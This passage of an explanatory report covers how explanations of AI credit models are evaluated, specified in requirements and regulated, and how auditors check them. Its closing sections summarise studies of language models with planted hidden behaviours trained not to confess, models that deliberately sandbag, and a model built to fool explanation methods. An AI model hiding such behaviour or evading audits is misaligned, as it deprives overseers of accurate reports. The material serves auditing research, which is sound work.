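Questionnaires are much cheaper than any of these tests. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues offer two in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). The Explanation Satisfaction Scale asks users who have already worked with the system to rate eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The statements cover understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, how to use the system, usefulness to the user's goals, accuracy, and when to trust it. The Explanation Goodness Checklist has seven similar items with yes/no answers, which independent researchers or experts use to judge the explanation itself before anyone uses it.

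Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, which is a weaker claim than that they actually understand it. They asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers which statements belonged in the scale, and removed one, about irrelevant details, that many found confusing. Answers to the remaining statements were highly consistent with each other. In another test, eight volunteers rated good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones scored much higher, but with so few raters the difference was only marginally significant. The test was also easy, because the bad explanations were sparse and contained mistakes.

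A harder test is whether users can spot an explanation that is fluent but empty. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical workers to claim Social Security, the US public pension. One group practised without explanations. Another practised with empty ones, such as "claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money". The third practised with useful ones, such as "this person will live long, so they should claim later for higher monthly payments". Everyone then took a test without help.

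The group with useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the group with empty ones and 2.87 for the group with none. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant on this measure, but the useful group also earned significantly higher accuracy bonuses than both other groups. Users were equally satisfied with the software agent whether its explanations were useful or empty. Ratings of the practice session and of the explanations' power were inconclusive. Both tended to be higher among people who did well in the test, so a high rating may partly reflect the user's ability.

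Ratings of reliance have a related problem, because they can track how often people follow a system's advice without showing whether they were right to follow it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the system followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425.

Ratings are still useful to the lender. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that satisfied users tended to rate an explanation's complexity as about right, while dissatisfied users more often called it too simple or too complex. If officers rate a screen 2 out of 5, the lender should find out whether they can read it, but even if they rate it 4.6, the lender should still test how many errors they catch with it.

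### Checking that a measure works

A trial needs a comparison group that sees the recommendations without the explanation. Otherwise the lender can't tell whether the explanation or the recommendation changed the officers' decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim also call for a comparison with explanations written by people. If a senior officer's two-line note helps more than a screen of SHAP values, the lender knows the screen could be better.

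The participants should be the people who will use the system. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices, typically members of the public or online workers, and that seven simulated the AI. Such studies are weak evidence about loan officers, who know what a suspicious bank statement looks like and are held responsible for a bad loan.

Most of the experiments asked people for an initial decision before showing them the advice, but the lender's officers see the recommendation immediately. Committing to an answer first may make people think harder or defend their choice. The lender should therefore run some trials in its normal order, even though it can't calculate RAIR or RSR from them.

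The cases should contain a realistic share of errors. For a trial with nurses, Stumpf and colleagues suggest a system that is right 80% of the time, because a lower rate might make the nurses unrealistically distrustful. By that standard, the ten-officer example has too many errors. Stumpf and colleagues also suggest reporting results separately for right and wrong recommendations.

Trials need many applications when the model's error rate is realistic. If ten officers judge 20 applications each and 20% of the recommendations are wrong, the lender can measure how often officers catch errors on only 40 wrong recommendations. A measured catch rate of 50% then has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, or more if some officers are much better than others. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 385 wrong recommendations, and so about 1,900 applications. At six minutes each,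 that is 190 hours of officers' time to test one screen. If the model were right 98% of the time, the lender would need ten times as many applications.

Finally, the lender should check whether officers who catch more errors in the trial have fewer refusals overturned on complaint in the following year. If they don't, the trial is probably measuring the wrong thing. Repayment records are less useful for this check because, as Stumpf and colleagues point out, nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Complaints provide some evidence about refused applicants, but only about those who complain.

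### The cost of trials, and simulated users

Experts are scarce and expensive, and a trial may take so long that the lender has replaced the model by the end. Raees and Papangelis report that people's reliance changes with their expertise and the difficulty of the task, so a result for personal loans may not hold for mortgages.

One reply is that language models could take the place of the participants. Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models on adaptations of five experiments with people. They didn't expect the models to reproduce people's scores, only to put the explanations in the same order. If a model's scores are too high by a similar amount for every explanation, the order survives. It is certain to survive when:

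difference between the model's two errors < difference between people's two average scores

In one of the original experiments, people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol. Those given counterfactual explanations scored 63.6%, and those given causal explanations scored 61.4%. Suppose a language model simulating these people scores 20 points too high with the counterfactual explanations and 21 points too high with the causal ones. Its scores would be 83.6% and 82.4%, which are in the correct order. If the second error were 24 points, the causal explanations would wrongly rank first. Simulated users are therefore least dependable when two explanations lead to similar scores, as two versions of the lender's screen probably would.

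Another of the experiments shows how uncertain the results can be. Seventy healthcare professionals had each used one of three dashboards to try to improve a prediction model by changing its training data. The dashboard that described both the data and the model helped most, followed by the one about the data and then the one about the model. Kenny and colleagues gave each language model the same job 100 times, with five attempts each time. The rankings of 12 of the 14 models correlated positively with the human ranking, but the confidence interval was entirely above zero for only five. A positive correlation is also easy to get by chance here, because three of the six possible rankings of three dashboards correlate positively with the human one.

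Across all five experiments, the models' rankings tended to agree with people's, and OpenAI and Qwen models generally came closest. Kenny and colleagues recommend simulated users as a supplement to tests with people. More capable models won't necessarily simulate people better. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations helped the stronger judge only half as much as the weaker one, because it could already predict many answers without them. A model that relies less on explanations than a loan officer does could underrate one the officer would find valuable. The lender could reasonably use simulated officers to reduce ten screen designs to three or four, then test those with its own staff.

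## The view that explanations should be checked against written requirements

Suppose the lender bought its explanation screen from a software supplier, and a trial shows that loan officers using it catch only 20% of outdated debt figures. The contract promised "clear and appropriate explanations", and the supplier says the screen meets this by showing accurate attributions in plain English. The lender can't prove a breach, because nobody agreed beforehand what "clear" meant or how many errors officers should catch.

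People who favour written requirements want to settle these points before anyone builds or buys the system. A good requirement specifies who receives the explanation, what it contains, the context in which they see it, and how it will be tested. The test can be a direct score, a task-based measure or both. The lender can put the requirement in a contract and withhold payment if the screen fails the test. An auditor can run the same test two years later without guessing what the lender meant, and a regulator can penalise a firm that doesn't meet the requirement. A requirement also makes somebody responsible for the result, which a faithfulness score or a trial with officers doesn't do by itself.

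### A quality to meet well enough

Software engineers call a requirement functional if it covers what a system does, such as estimating a probability of default, and non-functional if it covers a quality such as speed or security. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) treat explainability as non-functional, and their long-term aim is a standard process for certifying it. By their definition, an explanation makes any representative member of a target group understand a particular aspect of something in a particular context. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) quote this definition in *In Terms of Explainability*.

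Under this definition, "the credit model is explainable" is incomplete. "A loan officer with the application open can understand why the model recommends refusal" needs only a test to become a requirement. The word "representative" also matters. An earlier paper, *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019), points out that a symbol on a map can explain a detour to the average driver even if one inexperienced driver can't read it. The lender could likewise require most, rather than all, of the officers in a sample to pass a test.

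*How to choose an Explainability Method?* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021) reports Köhl and colleagues' view that developers should "satisfice" explainability needs instead of satisfying them. To satisfice is to reach a level that is good enough without looking for the best one. This is sensible because explanations have drawbacks. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) cites a literature review which found that explanations can make software easier to understand but can also harm its performance and security and make it more expensive to develop. Engineers can record such conflicts in a softgoal interdependency graph, which shows which qualities help or harm each other. The lender's graph would show that listing every input in a refusal letter makes the letter more complete but less readable, and makes the model easier to game.

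A satisfaction threshold is then the level beyond which the committee stops requiring improvement. If it requires officers to catch 60% of outdated figures, a supplier that reaches 60% has no duty to reach 70%. The committee should also consider the other qualities when it sets the threshold, since requiring six reasons instead of three may slow officers down. Satisficing doesn't determine which number the committee should choose. A contract needs a cut-off, even though a screen with a catch rate of 59% is hardly worse than one with 61%.

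### Levels and stakeholders in the standards

The engineering association IEEE has a transparency standard, IEEE 7001-2021, for autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which covers software such as loan recommendation systems as well as robots. It has a separate scale for each of five groups:

- end users
- the wider public and bystanders
- safety certifiers
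- incident and accident investigators
- lawyers and expert witnesses

Each scale runs from 0 to 5. An assessor doesn't measure how good a feature is, only whether the system demonstrably has it. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, summarise the levels for end users, to which the lender's loan officers would belong:

| Level | What end users get | Example for a loan officer |
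|---|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency | The recommendation alone |
| 1 | General information about how the system works | A manual |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form | An online guide to explore |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" in specific cases | The inputs that raised this applicant's estimate |
| 4 | Answers to "what if?" | A new estimate after the officer corrects the debt figure |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | More detail for a new officer or an unusual application |

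In a simplified version for robots, Winfield and colleagues say that a higher end-user level doesn't always include the lower ones, so a product could answer "why?" without having a manual. A lender that wants both should therefore ask for levels 1 and 3 by name. The simplified version also leaves level 5 undefined.

Winfield and colleagues recommend choosing the levels through an ethical risk assessment. Their example is a fictional company that designs a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals. The company chooses level 3 for accident investigators, which means a standard data log that includes the robot's high-level decisions. It also records that levels 4 and 5 aren't essential because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The lender could likewise record why it decides against a "what if?" function, and its auditor could then check whether the reason still holds.

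Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so the lender could comply by giving its officers a manual. Winfield and colleagues call a bare claim of compliance misleading and want assessors to report the level for every group.

A refused applicant doesn't fit neatly into any of the five groups. Applicants don't operate the credit model, and the levels for the wider public mostly concern whether a system identifies itself as a machine and what data it collects. The list of stakeholders in ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 suits the lender better. ISO (2025), the International Organization for Standardization, published this technical specification in September 2025 as a guide to methods for achieving stakeholders' explainability objectives. In a draft, ISO listed AI subjects, the people whom a system affects, separately from users, developers, auditors and regulators. The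 introduction gives examples of their objectives:

| Stakeholder | Example of an objective |
|---|---|
| Developers | Find and fix bugs |
| Users | Decide how much to rely on the system |
| Service providers | Demonstrate compliance with the law |
| Policy makers | Understand what explanation methods can and can't do |

These objectives are starting points for requirements, and the lender still has to add the content, context and test. It should also be careful about borrowing the draft's definitions, because they allow an explanation to express either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies what affected the system's decision, while a justification is information that would be sufficient to choose the decision, whether or not the system used it. If a language model drafted a refusal letter citing the applicant's short time in their job, but the credit model had refused the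 application because of debt, the letter would still count as an explanation under the draft definition as long as the short time in the job would have been a sufficient reason. A lender that wants faithful letters should require a rationale.

### A scoresheet for the lender

Winikoff and colleagues found the IEEE draft too thin on explainability, so they designed a scoresheet with more detail. Despite its name, it contains no numbers. The assessor ticks boxes, chooses between options such as "Low" and "High", and adds short notes. Before starting, the assessor has to identify the stakeholders, their goals and the acceptable level of risk, because a description that is adequate for a loan officer may be inadequate for an auditor. A completed sheet for the lender might look like this:

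| Part of the scoresheet | Entry |
|---|---|
| Access | The auditor can get the source code and training data, and can talk to the developers and to senior loan officers |
| Reliability of explanations | High for the attributions, which the data team tests by removing inputs; Low for refusal letters that a language model drafts |
| Information on how the system works | Yes |
| Information on how well it works | No, because nobody has documented its performance for self-employed applicants |
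| Features of individual explanations | Officers and applicants get different versions; neither can ask follow-up questions or see how confident the model is |
| Concepts in the explanations | Features, meaning the model's inputs |
| Questions answered | "Why?" and "How to be?" (what would lead to approval), but not "What if?" |
| Generation | Fully automated |

The "No" in the fourth row follows from a checklist that comes with the scoresheet. An assessor would normally tick "how well" only if the lender has adequately described the system's performance, risks and limitations. Winikoff and colleagues mention a loan tool that might be suitable only for salaried employees.

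The sheet also has a box for the scope of an explanation, which is how far it generalises. The lender tells the applicant for the $15,000 loan that the model would have recommended approval if debt repayments had taken 35% of income. This holds only if the other inputs stay the same. An applicant who pays off a loan but then changes jobs could be refused again, so the lender should state this limit in the letter before ticking the box.

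Because there is no total, strength in one part can't hide a serious gap in another, as it can in the averaged compliance scores of Sovrano and colleagues. For example, Winikoff and colleagues assessed ChatGPT by asking it to recommend activities for a city visit. They found that it could answer many types of question about its suggestions, but the researchers had no information about any steps to make those answers reflect the real reasons. ChatGPT would have done well on a count of ticks, but the separate entry on reliability shows that readers shouldn't depend on its explanations.

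Because the scoresheet gives no total, the committee also needs its own rule for approval. It could make certain entries mandatory, such as high reliability and a full account of the model's limitations, and treat follow-up questions as optional. Winikoff and colleagues suggest that a bank could specify a loan system this way, but they haven't tested the idea. They have applied the scoresheet to six systems, and nobody else had used it when they published. Assessors may well disagree. One might rate the lender's attributions "High" because the data team tests them, and another "Low" because SHAP software approximates the values. The lender could reduce this disagreement by defining "High" as a minimum result on the removal test.

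### Making a vague requirement testable

Requirements for explanations are hard to write. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), a study with Daimler Truck, participants struggled to write precise, testable specifications using any of three common documentation methods. When they wrote in structured sentences, they were unsure how to make the requirements measurable, and explainability often overlapped with fairness and accountability.

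Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) offer ten rules for writing requirements in *From Quality Properties to Practice*. They collected 24 desirable properties from published work and interviews with three developers, merged or dropped three, and had 20 practitioners rate the rest. The ten they chose are unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structuredness, singularity, objectivity, terminological clarity and completeness. Several overlap, but each comes with a practical instruction. For verifiability, writers should specify measurable criteria such as times, counts or percentages. For singularity, they should put each goal in its own requirement. For completeness, they should state the actor, the trigger, what the system does and the expected outcome.

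The lender's contract said: "The system shall provide loan officers with clear and appropriate explanations." Nobody can measure "clear" or "appropriate", and the sentence doesn't specify when the explanation appears or what it contains. Following the rules, the lender could replace it with two requirements, one for what the screen displays and one for what officers can do with it:

| Part | Display | Error-catching |
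|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The loan officer who decides the application | Loan officers who did not help to design the screen |
| Context | The model recommends refusal and the officer has not yet recorded a decision | Officers work at their normal pace |
| Content | The three inputs that raised the estimate most, each beside the document that supports it | The same screen |
| Test | Software checks 1,000 refusals, and at least 995 screens show the right inputs and documents | An auditor puts an outdated debt figure in 100 of 500 past applications; officers catch at least 60 and raise false alarms on at most 20 of the other 400 |

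The numbers are invented, but the lender and the supplier could now agree on whether the screen had passed. A screen with a true catch rate of exactly 60% would fail this trial nearly half the time by chance, so the contract should also specify whether the supplier may repeat the trial after a narrow failure, and with how many applications.

A well-worded requirement can still address the wrong problem. Practitioners ranked correctness among the most important properties, but Obaidi and colleagues left it out of the rules because nobody can judge it from the text alone. The lender might write a perfectly worded requirement about outdated debt figures when its officers' worst mistakes concern income. It should look at complaints and talk to officers before writing requirements. A sentence template can help with those conversations. Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation and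 Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context*, combined one with short scenarios for software that recognises the stages of an operation. They report that existing requirements became more complete, although they had to simplify the method after feedback.

Obaidi and colleagues also built a tool in which a language model drafts requirements, checks them against the ten rules and suggests corrections. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time per requirement fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds, a saving of 23.5%. Everyone wrote by hand first, so practice may explain part of the saving. Even at that rate, a lender with 50 requirements would save only about 22 minutes.

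Eighteen software developers then rated the results, and their ratings showed no significant difference in quality between the two sets. With so few raters, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. It also doesn't show whether the rules improve requirements, because participants followed them in both conditions. Some of the tool's drafts were vague. One called for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand", without specifying which parts were difficult, when the explanations should appear or how anyone could check the result.

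### What EU law requires

If the lender served people in the EU, its credit model would count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's credit category excludes models that detect financial fraud. Three articles concern explanations:

| Article | Who has the duty | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider, which develops the system | Make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and supply instructions |
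| 14 | Mainly the provider | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, watch for over-reliance and override it |
| 86 | The deployer, which uses the system | Give affected people who ask a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision |

Under the EU AI Act, a lender that builds its own model is both provider and deployer. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the affected person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) notes that lawyers and researchers dispute whether the Act requires explanation methods such as SHAP.

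EU data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to information about automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice interpreted that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to protect trade secrets has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

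This ruling may still apply to the lender even though its officers make the final decision. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court treated producing a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender draws strongly on the score. The lender would therefore have a weak defence if its officers approved almost every recommendation without checking it.

None of these provisions or rulings sets a numerical threshold, such as a minimum faithfulness score or the share of applicants who must understand a lender's letter. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis by Walke and colleagues, who found the AI Act too abstract to yield specific metrics.

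The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley (2026), delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for stand-alone systems, including credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). For high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS (2026) lists late standards and guidance among the reasons for the delay.

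The delay may not cover Article 86. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) says it applies to most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, which includes Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86. The lender should take legal advice before assuming that refused applicants have to wait until December 2027 for an explanation under the Act. The GDPR right applies in any case.

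Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general duties into technical specifications, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the duties they cover. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request of 27 November 2026 for more openness about how the standards are developed. The EU's Official Journal published guidelines on transparency on 12 November, according to InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026), but they concern the separate duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT (2026), but don't determine how good the explanation of a credit decision has to be.

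### Explanations that pass a checklist but help nobody

The lender could reach IEEE's level 3 by showing officers SHAP plots that none of them can read. The plots count as an answer to "why?", so an assessor could mark the feature as present. A supplier paid to fill in a checklist has a strong incentive to spend as little as possible on it, and a committee that sees a complete sheet may stop asking questions. Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2022) argue that nobody can evaluate an explanation without involving the person who receives it, which would make any list of features insufficient.

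Defenders of written requirements can reply that the lender should add a comprehension test to the requirement. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, define understanding in terms of people's abilities, so the lender can test for it. The lender could show refusal letters to 50 people with backgrounds like its applicants' and require at least 40 to correctly identify what would have led to approval. The Court of Justice did not prescribe such a test, but a good result would be useful evidence that the letters are intelligible.

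This convincingly answers the objection about checklists, although the lender has to choose carefully which ability to test. Bohlender and Köhl warn that an engineer who receives a ready-made fix may be able to repair a bug without understanding it. Similarly, officers might catch every outdated debt figure because the screen puts a red warning beside it. That result would be useful, but the lender would need a separate test to find out whether those officers could explain a refusal to an applicant.

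Comprehension tests also make requirements more expensive to check. The lender could run the display test weekly and use trials with people only for the first approval and for major changes to the screen or model. It should keep the test cases secret from the supplier, who could otherwise design a screen that catches the 100 planted errors but few others.

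## The view that explanations are weak evidence and other safeguards should carry the weight

A written requirement can specify the test an explanation must pass, but the lender still chooses the credit model, the explanation method and the method's settings. The lender also has a reason to look good, because if an auditor finds that the model penalises applicants from certain postcodes, the lender may have to withdraw it and compensate the people it refused. Critics therefore treat the lender's explanation as a statement from an interested party. They want auditors to rely on evidence the lender can't shape as easily, such as access to the model and tests they design themselves. They also want limits on where the lender may use the model.

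Even an honest explanation doesn't correct the system it describes. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* gives the example of a simple algorithm that set students' exam grades in England partly from their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. The students could see how it worked, and they protested. The commentary concludes that people also need independent auditing and liability rules.

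### Explanations between opponents

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. When a company debugs its own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. A loan refusal is adversarial because the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, and the lender would prefer an explanation that makes this difficult.

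The lender can influence the explanation without telling a lie, because it makes at least four choices that have no single right answer:

| Choice | Effect on explanations |
|---|---|
| Explanation method | Four methods gave markedly different attributions for the same person and model |
| Settings | LIME's results depend on how many altered copies it makes and how much weight it gives to distant ones |
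| Model | Two models agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently |
| Reference group | In a constructed example, a different comparison group moved almost all of the attribution from one input to another |

Counterfactuals leave even more room to choose which explanation to give. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant in a German credit dataset with 20 inputs. A lender could tell a refused applicant to reduce their debt without mentioning that a different age would also have led to approval.

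The effect of the reference group is easy to calculate for a simple model. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.3 percentage points for each extra percent of income spent on debt, and by 3 points for each missed card payment. The applicant for the $15,000 loan spends 46% of income on debt and has missed two payments. SHAP compares these values with the averages in a group that the lender selects:

| Reference group | Average debt share | Average missed payments | Contribution of debt | Contribution of missed payments |
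|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 16% | 0 | 0.3 × 30 = 9 points | 6 points |
| Applicants with a car loan | 36% | 0 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 points | 6 points |

Debt is the main reason in the first row and the second most important in the other. The estimate is 27% in both rows because the second group has a higher average estimate. Both explanations would pass a faithfulness test if the data team replaced each removed value with the average of the group used in that explanation. A lender that knew its debt figures were often out of date could choose the second group and draw less attention to them.

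A lender could also manipulate explanations deliberately. LIME and many versions of SHAP run the model on artificial applications, some of which resemble no real applicant. A dishonest lender could build a model that ignores postcodes in those artificial cases but uses them for real people. The attributions would then give postcode little weight even though it decided real refusals. Bordt and colleagues cite experiments that manipulated explanation methods by exploiting the difference between artificial and real cases. An auditor who reads the code might discover this, but would find it much harder to object when the lender has only picked one of two equally accurate models.

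People who hold this view advise auditors to test the model directly. Auditors already need permission to run the model on chosen cases to check whether an explanation reflects how the model works. With that permission, they can take 1,000 past applications, change only the postcodes, and count how many recommendations change. If 40 do, the model uses postcodes, regardless of the lender's explanations.

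This argument is strong for faults that an auditor already suspects but weaker for others, since changing postcodes won't reveal that the model treats a particular employer as a sign of default. Bordt and colleagues themselves say it is an open question how much an auditor can establish by querying a model. They add that a regulator who wants to leave developers no discretion would have to ban models that people can't read directly. They expected readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where the parties have opposing interests.

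### Checking explanations from outside

Suppose a consumer group can't run the credit model, so it collects decisions and explanations from applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases such a group would need. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule together with the region in which the rule should hold. For example, a refusal letter might state that the model refuses people who spend over 40% of income on debt and have missed at least two payments. The group can check the rule against other applicants in that region:

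local loss = share of applicants in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree

If the group finds 40 such applicants and the model refused 38 of them, the estimated local loss is 5%. But the lender could add conditions about savings, employer and length of residence until the rule fits only one applicant in a million. The group would then probably find nobody else in the region, and couldn't tell whether the lender had made the rule up.

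The share of applicants in the smallest region is called the locality, λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With fewer cases, every auditing procedure has some model and set of explanations for which it gives an inaccurate answer at least a third of the time. They also describe a procedure that works with about this many cases, ignoring constants and logarithms:

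cases = 1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

Here γ is the local loss at which the auditor counts an explanation as bad, and ε₁ and ε₂ are margins of error. If λ falls from 1% to 0.01%, the second term becomes 100 times larger.

Regions can shrink very quickly as the number of inputs, d, increases. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres and each explanation fits a linear rule inside a ball around the case. For a case on the outer sphere, the rule either disagrees with the model in at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. At the lender's rate of 2,000 applications a week, a group that received every decision would wait this long, on average, for one more case in a region of that size:

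| Inputs | Largest region | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | Less than a day |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | About ten weeks |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | About 11,000 years |

Loan applicants aren't spread over spheres, so the real figures could be much better. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider explanations from Anchors, the method that produces if-then rules, auditable for tabular data with few inputs. Their results also don't cover SHAP, because it doesn't specify a region. But this means a SHAP value gives the consumer group no rule to check against other applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that explanations of complex models need an auditor with more access to the model.

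### How much work explanations can save

An auditor who can run the model might still finish sooner with explanations. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) count the queries an auditor needs to find out whether changing one input alone can change a model's prediction. The simplest method is to test random pairs of applications that differ only in one input, such as postcode. If the difference in postcode changes the prediction in at least 1% of pairs, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one such pair.

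For particular kinds of model, explanations allow other methods:

| Model | Explanation | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None | About (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) pairs |
| Linear | Nearest counterfactual | 1 |
| Linear | Anchors | Grows with d × log(1/ε) |
| One decision tree | Path through the tree | Grows with the number of nodes |

In the first row, ε is the smallest share of affected pairs that the auditor needs to detect, and δ is the accepted chance of missing it. Anchors give no advantage in the worst case, but typical anchors considerably reduced the number of queries in experiments. Decision paths also did much better on average than in the worst case.

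Counterfactuals work so well here because the model is linear. Suppose it gives debt a weight of 4 and a postcode score a weight of 3. The nearest application with the opposite result lies straight across the boundary between approval and refusal, so its debt and postcode score differ from the original's in the ratio 4 to 3. If postcode had no weight, the nearest counterfactual would have the same postcode score as the original, so one counterfactual is enough to show whether the model uses postcode.

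But Yadav and colleagues assume for these results that whoever holds the model answers truthfully. A dishonest lender could return a counterfactual that changes only the debt. The auditor could confirm that this change reverses the decision, but that wouldn't prove it was the nearest counterfactual. The lender's real model also combines several hundred trees, so neither the linear result nor the single-tree result applies to it. Testing random pairs works for any model and doesn't require explanations. The auditor only has to check that the lender is running the model it really uses, for instance by comparing the model's answers with past decisions.

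### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers have also tested whether explanations help people find faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to rely on irrelevant signals, such as a text tag or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. Some participants received a warning about possible irrelevant signals and others didn't. These are the median answers for the faulty models, where 1 means "definitely not" and 5 means "definitely":

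| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution to parts of the image | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more hesitant about the faulty models, but only the group with both a warning and the concept method rejected them. Hesitation wasn't always a sign of insight, since people who saw influential training images also gave the sound models a median rating of 3. In a separate test without participants, attribution methods often highlighted the planted signal even when the model didn't rely on it, which could lead an auditor to look for a fault that doesn't exist.

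The auditor in *XAudit* who already suspects postcodes is therefore much better placed than one who has no idea what is wrong. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) partly disputes this pessimism, suggesting that some methods may reveal unsuspected signals, and offers a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do so.

Recent experiments with language models use interpretability tools, which read or alter a model's internal activity. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times for every combination of model and tool:

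| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many invitations to write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many forced openings to the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus internal adjustments meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools did not need access to the model's internals. They used a second language model to write varied prompts, which was essential because simpler versions did no better than ordinary chat. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly against confession.

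Sheshadri and colleagues found that useful evidence often didn't lead to a right answer. One tool showed activity related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. "Honest" versions of models sometimes reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

Behavioural tests can fail too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a human team tried to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. It classified only one correctly, and two after it was allowed to train the models.

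Planted faults may also make the tools look better than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a small programming function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers' software renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, which showed that the misleading names had caused it.

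The software ran thousands of investigations like this one, and the researchers turned the results into a prediction test. A separate AI system read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. It could also consult one of three interpretability tools up to five times. An edit counted as effective if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if by at most 15. None of the tools improved the predictions, and this held for different predictors and target models.

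A planted behaviour often leaves a trace unrelated to the conversation, so an investigator can notice that it is out of place. A natural error usually comes from something in the conversation itself. The tools tended to describe both the cause and the behaviour, but one of them explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the effective edits. An auditor who tests explanations by planting faults in the credit model should therefore include some subtle ones, such as a slightly excessive weight on an ordinary input.

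The predictor in this experiment couldn't edit the conversation, since that would have given away the answer, but a real auditor with access could. Karvonen and colleagues point out that interpretability tools matter most where no such edit exists, for example when somebody wants to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. Their result is discouraging for those cases but not conclusive. For an ordinary question about a loan, the auditor can change the input, which is what solved the Gemma case.

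### A waiver in exchange for safeguards

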